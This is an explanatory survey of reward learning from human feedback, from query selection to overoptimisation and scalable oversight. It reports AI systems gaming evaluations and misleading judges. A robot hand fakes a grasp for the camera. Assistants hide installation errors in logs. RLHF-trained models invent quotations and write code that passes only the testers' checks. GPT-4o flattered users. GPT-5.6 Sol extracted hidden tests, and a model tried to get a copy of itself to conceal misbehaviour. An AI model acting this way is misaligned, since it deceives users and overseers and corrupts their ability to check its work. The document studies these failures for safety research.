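Disagreement and information gain can rank pairs differently. Predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have about twice the variance of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75, but a lower expected information gain (0.08 bits versus 0.11). In the second set, two models give one of the answers a probability of only 0.01, so that answer would be strong evidence against them.

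Information about the reward helps only if it can change what the robot does. In the example, each model assigns one way of dealing with the dirt about 2.2 more units of reward than the other. Two of the three models assign the higher reward to using the rug, so without an answer the robot sweeps the dirt under it. There is a 37% chance that the person will answer that they prefer dirt on the floor. That answer would raise the probability that the third model is right from 33% to 82%, and the robot would then not use the rug. On average, asking the question increases the expected reward by about 0.5 units.

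But suppose that the robot can also carry the dirt to the bin, and that all three models rate this far above both other options. The robot will then use the bin whatever the person says. The question still has an expected information gain of 0.48 bits, more than many others the robot could ask, but the answer would not improve the final policy. Calculating exactly how much each question would improve the policy requires working out a new policy for every possible answer, so researchers mostly use the rules that need less computation.

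All of these rules score one pair at a time. Clarke points out that they can therefore undervalue a comparison that, combined with earlier ones, settles the order of clips nobody has compared directly.

### Grasping objects and avoiding lava

Two years before the Concrete Problems paper, *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) applied query selection to a robot learning to grasp objects. The researchers chose grasping because it has no reliable automatic measure of success. As the policy changed, the program chose which of the robot's attempts a human expert would rate. The learned reward also worked on a similar task.

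In a longer version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) compared several standard selection rules and added one called expected policy divergence, which favours ratings likely to change the policy. They tried it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum. Their reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An ordinary neural network does not do this reliably, so later researchers trained several networks and measured how much their predictions differed.

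Clarke wanted to know why choosing comparisons by disagreement had improved performance on some of the 2017 tasks and reduced it on others. The thesis tests seven possible explanations on small tasks. A program supplied the comparisons, and the reward model consisted of five networks. On the first task, balancing a pole on a cart, agents could learn from around 30 comparisons, which fits the expectation in 2016 that this reward would need very few labels. None of the four selection rules Clarke tried did significantly better than random choice.

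Asking too many questions at once caused some of the trouble. Information gain worked better when the agent chose one pair at a time than when it chose ten together. The ten highest-scoring pairs may all concern the same gap in the model's knowledge, so the first answer can make the other nine unnecessary.

Faulty uncertainty estimates did not seem to explain the failure. In one test, Clarke added 50 copies of a single pair to the 50 candidates. Random choice then wasted many questions on copies and did much worse, while the information-gain rule did about as well as before. Clarke favored the explanation that the task was too easy. Uncertainty estimates tend to be poor until a model has been trained on a few dozen labels, and by then the agent could already balance the pole.

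Results on a harder task supported this. The agent had to cross a grid of 16 squares to a goal worth 1 point, avoiding a lava square that took away 1 point. When it moved at random, about 95% of its clips scored nothing, 4% ended in lava and 1% reached the goal. Two random clips would both score nothing about 90% of the time, so most random comparisons would be useless. Choosing comparisons by disagreement or by information gain worked better than choosing them at random, although Clarke averaged only three runs.

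The grid also shows how selection could fail on a larger task. Comparing every clip with every other takes too long, so the program draws candidate pairs at random and chooses among those. If 1% of clips reach the goal, a pool of 50 pairs will contain about one pair with such a clip. If only one clip in 10,000 does, about one pool in a hundred will contain such a pair, so the selection rule will usually have no useful pair to choose. Clarke concluded that selection should help when a task needs more than a few dozen labels and informative behaviour is uncommon but still frequent enough to get into the pool.

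### When the reward models share their mistakes

Clarke's networks started from different random settings, but reward models for language usually start as copies of one pretrained model. Gleave and Irving tested whether such copies disagree in useful ways. They gave each copy a new, random final layer, then trained the whole network on its own sample of Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries.

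The training set held 92,858 comparisons, and the program could see the human answers to 4,096 of them. To select each one, it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that looked most informative. Gleave and Irving tried three rules for picking: the least certain prediction, the largest disagreement among models, and the highest reward according to one randomly chosen model. None led to significantly more accurate predictions than choosing comparisons at random.

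They then checked whether the models disagreed more where they were more wrong. They trained a separate model on all the data and used it as the labeller, so that they knew the exact probability of each answer. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three reward models and 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that greater disagreement always came with greater error. Even with 42 models, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

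Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies remained too similar. For instance, if the pretrained model associates fluent writing with accuracy, every copy may confidently prefer a fluent summary that contains a false claim. The copies would then agree on the pair for which they most need a human answer. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but makes it harder to identify which comparisons still need labels. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models separately, or using ensembles of thousands of models.

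People had also given contradictory answers on some pairs. A rule that selects pairs with uncertain predictions will often pick these, where one more answer adds little information. Gleave and Irving studied only summaries, and the program could choose only among existing pairs. A program that wrote new summaries to resolve a particular uncertainty might do better.

### Letting the reward model label its own data

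An agent produces far more behaviour than people can compare. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also trains the reward model on some of the unlabelled behaviour. The model first learns from labelled comparisons. It then predicts the answers for unlabelled pairs and adds each prediction made with at least 99% confidence, or 99.9% on some tasks, to its training data. Park and colleagues drew ten unlabelled pairs for each labelled one, so 400 labelled comparisons would come with 4,000 unlabelled pairs, of which the model would use only those that met the threshold.

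SURF also trims both clips to a shorter stretch chosen at random and keeps the label, on the assumption that a person would usually give the same answer. This lets the model learn something even from its own predictions, because it has to find a rule that still works when a clip starts slightly earlier or later. The assumption can fail if the cut removes the moment that decided the comparison, such as the landing of a backflip.

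On a complex simulated task where a robot handles objects, agents trained with SURF succeeded almost every time after a few hundred comparisons. Agents trained with PEBBLE, the method SURF builds on, succeeded about half the time with the same number. A program supplied the comparisons and always preferred the clip with more true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well SURF would work if people made mistakes in their comparisons.

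Park and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels can do serious damage, and they therefore set the confidence threshold high. A single confident mistake has little effect, however. If the model gives one clip a 99% chance of being preferred, its own label pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of only 0.01. A contrary answer from a person would push them together with a strength of 0.99, outweighing about 99 of the model's own labels on that pair.

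However, people can correct a mistake only if they are given a comparison that reveals it. SURF selects comparisons on which its reward models disagree, so if all the models confidently make the same mistake, people are unlikely to be asked about it. For example, suppose people have compared only rooms with visible dirt and rooms without it. The models may then be 99.9% confident that a room with dirt under the rug is better than one with a little dust on the floor. SURF would add that judgement to the training data, which would make the models still more confident.

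### How much do recent methods save?

Experiments on language models in 2026 produced very different estimates of how many comparisons can be saved. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports more than a tenfold saving. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) reports a sixfold saving, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found little or none. The table compares these results with the earlier experiment on summaries.

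| Study | Saving in labels | Compared with | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | None | Random choice | People |
| Asghari and colleagues | Under 20,000 did the work of 200,000 | Collecting all labels before training the policy | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Melikidze and colleagues | One sixth of the data gave equal or better results | Random choice and fixed ways of pairing answers | A language model |
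| Oh and colleagues | Little or none | Random choice | Reward models and GPT-5 models |

Asghari and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the program selects for comparison the two on which 100 small networks disagree most. These networks share one large pretrained model, but the researchers add a fixed random component to each so that their predictions differ where there is little data. In one example, where the model must say whether a comment is positive or negative, the program compares "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."

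Only part of the tenfold reduction in comparisons comes from choosing which pairs of answers to compare. The new method also updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, while the baseline collects all its comparisons on the original model's answers. An intermediate version with frequent updates and randomly chosen pairs also beat the baseline. The same simulated rater supplied the labels and scored the final models. The rater was trained on real human feedback, but a higher score could mean either that people would like the model better or that the model has learned the rater's quirks.

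Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion under the older method, a thousandfold saving. They had only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison each, so this extends the older method's curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they could test. They fitted each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. Setting two such curves equal shows that the labels the older method needs grow as a power of those the new one uses. If 20,000 labels match 200,000 and a million match a billion, that power is about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The projection therefore depends heavily on small details of the fitted curves.

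Melikidze and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, had 30 language models write answers and compared ways of choosing two of the answers for a judge. They used the judge's preferences to train a language model by direct preference optimisation and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Pair chosen for each prompt | Language model | Reward model |
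|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Answers from a small and a large Qwen model, without a judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Asking people about the most uncertain comparisons trained the language model less well than asking about random ones. Of the selection rules that used a judge, the best one chose pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two similarly strong answers give a noisy training signal, whereas a strong and a weak answer give a clear signal of what to do and what to avoid. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labels for such pairs worked better than training on 60,000 random ones.

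A judge's answer to such a question is often predictable, though. The method in the last row uses no judge and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It produced the best language model, but its reward model was far worse than the one from random choice. Fewer labels can therefore be enough to improve a model's answers but not to teach a reward model which answers people prefer. The sixfold saving also does not count the computing needed to generate 30 answers to every prompt.

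Oh and colleagues also chose pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in reward, but first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions. Selecting prompts and pairs this way made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long as choosing at random, and it did not consistently improve results. It did prevent one small model from sometimes losing much of its general ability.

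The two results may differ because the researchers had different answers to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues could pair an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, while Oh and colleagues drew every answer from the model they were training, so the differences in quality were probably smaller. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the model being trained are already informative enough for a random choice to work well. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tries to change which answers the model produces by giving it a bonus for exploring kinds of answer that past comparisons leave uncertain. Zhang reports that this method uses labels more efficiently than strong alternatives.

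## Where does training on human judgements go wrong?

Researchers kept the 2016 idea of training agents on few human labels but gave up the idea that each label should be thorough. Amodei and colleagues wanted the labels to come from careful evaluations, such as a user's verdict after several hours of inspecting an office. A year later, the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues judged a small share of the agents' behaviour and looked at each pair of clips for only a few seconds. People who compare texts for language models may take minutes, which is still far from a careful inspection.

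In the 2016 plan, the office robot would train on an easily measured proxy, such as visible dirt, and an occasional thorough inspection would show it where the proxy was wrong. In RLHF, the reward model is the proxy, and people correct it with quick judgements. No thorough inspection checks those judgements, so when people miss something, such as dirt under a rug, the mistake goes uncorrected.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures of an answer: whether it is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how highly the training reward scores it. Training directly raises only the score. A high-scoring answer can still be bad, either because the reward model misrepresents the person's judgement or because the person misjudges the answer. More human comparisons help correct the reward model's errors,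 but if people share a mistake, they only teach the reward model to copy it more accurately.

### When the reward model misrepresents the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the reward model's errors in an experiment without human judges. As the judge, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and they treated its score as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured the gold score of its answers along the way. Using human judges for these measurements would have cost too much.

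They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

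$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors later lower it.

To find the peak, set the slope of each curve to zero. For best-of-$n$, this gives $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it gives $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$, so

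$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=\beta\,d_{\text{peak}}.$$

The table uses illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ for reinforcement learning, which put the peak at $d=e^{1.5}$, or a KL divergence of about 20.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

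At a divergence of 100, this model is worse than it was at 1, and by 200 it is worse than before training began. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly with $n$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak would come at a divergence of 6.25, which is reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

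Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the reward. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then also selects for lucky noise, and each extra unit of proxy score brings on average only

$$\frac{1}{1+0.25}=0.8$$

units of true reward. This is disappointing, but the true reward still goes up. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be consistently better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. It then goes on rewarding length in answers that are already much too long. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

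With larger reward models, $\beta$ was smaller, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for systems capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs were not.

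### Do the remedies work?

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting model, but in these experiments it had only the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the policy's gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. Stopping at the right time requires knowing when the answers stop improving, and a developer without a gold reward model can find that out only by paying people to judge the answers as training continues.

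Fresh labels address the cause, since they show the reward model the kind of answers that the policy now writes. If the developer collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model in each of $k$ equal stages, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, the formula predicts

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

In the example above, moving a distance of 10 gives a gold score of 0.8 in one stage and 6.3 in four stages of 2.5 each. Gao and colleagues said this improvement could hold only up to some maximum number of stages, and that their assumptions needed testing.

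Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with small models, again using a larger reward model as the judge. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, especially when they kept all the earlier comparisons in the training data. But for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every design they tested. Gao and colleagues' assumptions therefore look too optimistic, since they imply that rounds of the same length would all add the same gain. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original model each time was safer, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

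Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two such rules from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One lowers an answer's reward when the models' scores vary widely, and the other uses the lowest score. Suppose three models give a strange answer scores of 9, 2 and 1, and all give an ordinary answer a 3. The strange answer has the higher average, 4, but its lowest score is 1, so the second rule favours the ordinary answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which cautious rules like these substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the labels contained random errors.

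These rules fail if all the models make the same mistake. Gleave and Irving had suspected that copies of one pretrained model would be too similar, and suggested pretraining several models separately. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that this worked better than varying only the later training, and that both kinds of ensemble worked better than a single reward model. But the separately pretrained models still shared some errors, and the policy exploited them.

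Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits models trained by direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging their answers. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

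The number of comparisons also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. This formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit, apart from constant factors. The logarithm makes extra labels expensive. Raising $M$ from 10,000 to 100,000 lifts the ceiling by only about 12%.

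### The hand that seemed to grasp

All these experiments treat the judge as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues noted that this leaves out cases where people's labels don't match what they really want, and gave an example from the 2017 work on human comparisons.

OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge clips filmed by one camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

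The reward model may have represented the judges accurately, since people who saw these clips thought the hand was grasping the object. The remedies for overoptimisation would not have helped, because new comparisons from the same camera would repeat the mistake and several reward models trained on them would agree on it. The judges needed a better view. Evaluating even a few episodes thoroughly, for instance from a second angle, could have shown that the hand was empty. Drawing the lines was an easy way to improve every later judgement, but someone first had to realise that the grasp was false.

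### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of such cases. In its model, the agent sees everything that happens, while the judge sees only part of it and guesses the rest. In one example, an AI assistant installs software while the judge reads a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the judge can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

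Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure shown in the log is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log shows nothing, the judge thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and so values such a log at $0.25\times(-6)=-1.5$.

| Assistant's policy | True average value | Average value as it looks to the judge |
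|---|---|---|
| Try, and leave errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Try, and hide errors | 0 | 2.25 |
| Don't try | 0 | −1.5 |

An agent trained on this judge's comparisons learns to hide its errors. Hiding them would stop benefiting the agent only if the judge suspected a hidden failure behind more than two thirds of the logs that show no errors.

But suspicion causes problems too. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can choose to produce a long, detailed log that the judge would rather not read. If the judge is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

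They define both faults exactly. Let $G$ be the true total reward of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the reward that the judge expects from what is visible. The run's overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}}).$$

A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if its average overestimation ($E^+$) is higher than the best policy's and it looks better to the judge. It shows "overjustification" if its average underestimation ($E^-$) is lower than the best policy's but it actually performs worse. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 2.25.

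Lang and colleagues proved that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways to go wrong when the situation fully determines what the judge sees. If the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of the two. This holds even with unlimited comparisons, and also for direct preference optimisation. The theory doesn't require the agent to intend deception, because training strengthens whatever looks good.

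The theory assumes that the judge doesn't know the agent's policy. A judge who knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly would account for hidden errors, and the gap would disappear, but Lang and colleagues call such a judge unrealistic.

A learning algorithm could instead allow for what the judge can't see. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth test, no algorithm could have been sure of finding the best policy from the comparisons, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so people's answers can't show how much worse they consider the version with suppression. Taking judges' beliefs into account also requires knowing what each judge believes. Lang and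 colleagues also mention mixing a few expensive evaluations by people who see everything with many cheap ones by people who don't, which is close to the 2016 plan.

### Are people misled in practice?

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to detect. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it. All the judges were paid more for correct judgements.

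These people tested the models but did not train them. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from earlier human evaluations of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this reward because the students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

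| Task and training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluations of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, people judged the trained model's answers less accurately than they would have by tossing a coin. They were not far above chance before the model was trained, however, so three minutes was barely enough to judge even the original model's answers.

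Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the testers hadn't become careless. The trained reading models invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the tests people thought of. In one case, its program passed all of the tester's checks but only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program failed the tester's first check but passed 58% of the full set.

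When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible. The researchers also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

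Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the experiment was not ordinary RLHF. They examined the code for the reading task and found that the reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for being convincing but not for being correct. During training, the policy was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases it could do little except guess and sound plausible. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

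They then reran the version with general preferences, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the score and the accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions, so the original effect depended on more than the missing text.

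Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two experiments. They report that the original researchers regarded the limited information as part of the design, since human evaluators have the same limitation. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive to mislead is in normal training, though they don't dispute that training on human feedback can create one.

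Their criticism greatly weakens the reading results as evidence about companies' usual practice. The results still have some value, because a reward model without access to the story is in much the same position as the judge in Lang and colleagues' theory. The programming result is stronger evidence. The training also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But most problems were complete. The model was trained to pass a few easy tests and got better at passing them, and this reward closely resembled how people actually checked programs.

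### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the rollout the next day. The update made the model too eager to please, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

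OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their feedback probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

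Pressing a button to rate an answer takes even less time than comparing two clips, and users may do it long before they learn whether the advice was good. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can enjoy an encouraging answer today and regret following it a month later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users may have been right about what they liked, but OpenAI had used that as a measure of what would help them.

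The same kind of judgement also hid the problem before release. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automatic tests generally looked good, but none of its tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, though the testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would give more weight to the expert testers' impressions and would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements looked good.

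### How much does careful judgement help?

These cases give some support to the 2016 idea that a few thorough evaluations are valuable. Experts who talked with GPT-4o at length noticed a problem that a much larger amount of quick feedback had missed. Stiennon and colleagues had shown that trained and closely supervised labellers agree with researchers much more often. Wen and colleagues also relied on careful human work when they used correct answers as the reward, because several people without time limits had established the answers to the reading questions.

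Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time for a given task, so their results can't show whether ten minutes of reading instead of three would have prevented the effect. They noted that more capable judges, or more detailed feedback than "correct" or "incorrect", might also change the results. Extra time helps only when the evidence is available. A person could watch the clip of the robot hand for an hour without learning that the hand was empty, and rereading an installation log won't reveal errors that were removed from it.

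### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

By 2026, judging how an AI system got a result could matter more than measuring the result. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, its early submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts.

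| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR was testing a finished model and did not trace the cheating to human feedback or any other part of its training. The example is relevant because the automatic score did not reveal the cheating. If METR had accepted every passing result, its estimate would have been more than 20 times as high.

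METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open. It thought that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and concealment, OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on how its written reasoning looked, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

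A later model that appeared to misbehave less might not be safer, because it could have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave well. METR had some reason to worry about this, since OpenAI had reported attempts by its model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR said that tests before release can't show which of these a model has learned, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

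## Can people be helped to judge work they could not judge alone?

Suppose an AI system has summarised a 100,000-word novel, and someone who has never read the novel has to say whether the summary is good. Reading the book at 250 words a minute would take nearly seven hours, and training may need thousands of such judgements. In 2018, researchers including several who had worked on the 2017 comparison experiments proposed three ways to help. In amplification, the person splits the question into smaller ones and passes them to copies of the AI system. In recursive reward modelling, people first train AI assistants to help with the evaluation. In debate, two AI systems argue about the summary and the person decides which is right. Judgements made with any of these methods can train a reward model as before.

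### Splitting the question

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person $H$ and the AI system $X$. $H$ can't tell whether the whole summary is accurate, but can ask $X$ whether the captain dies in the storm, or whether the summary leaves out a main character. Separate copies of $X$ answer these questions, and $H$ combines the answers into a verdict. The paper calls this team $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. $X$ then learns to predict the team's verdicts so that it can reach them alone.

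At first $X$ answers at random, so the team can answer only what $H$ can work out alone, such as whether one paragraph mentions a storm. Once $X$ has learned to answer questions about paragraphs, $H$ can combine its answers to judge a page, and later a chapter. To save human time, a second model learns to split questions and combine answers as $H$ does, and it does this for most of the training data.

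The researchers tested this on five small computing problems. In one, $X$ sees where each of 64 items moves in a single shuffle, and has to say where an item will be after as many as 63 repeats. If $\sigma^k(x)$ is the position of item $x$ after $k$ shuffles, then

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big).$$

To find an item's position after 12 shuffles, $H$ asks where it will be after 6, then where an item in that position will be after another 6. $X$ learned all five problems almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. That system needed tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question.

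A program played the role of $H$, so no people took part. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions. They were optimistic because the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If a person working with ten copies of $X$ does 10% better than one copy alone, $X$ can still learn from their combined work.

### Training assistants to help with the evaluation

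Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels, which people would find slow and expensive to judge. The researchers would first use ordinary human feedback to train assistants to extract the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar, because those jobs are easier to judge than a novel. People would then use the assistants' reports to give feedback on the novels. To help people judge a summary of a book, one assistant might list the events of each chapter and another might find the passages that support or contradict each sentence of the summary.

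In Leike and colleagues' proposal, the agent learns to earn the approval of a person with assistants, whereas $X$ in the amplification experiments imitated the team's answers. The agent might therefore write a better summary than they could, but it might also learn what they fail to check. People therefore have to divide the evaluation so that the parts cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks the ending, the agent can get it wrong without losing approval. Leike and colleagues suggest that one assistant could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions.

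*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied a related method to novels. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise small sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries repeatedly until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, relying on the lower-level summaries when they worked at higher levels.

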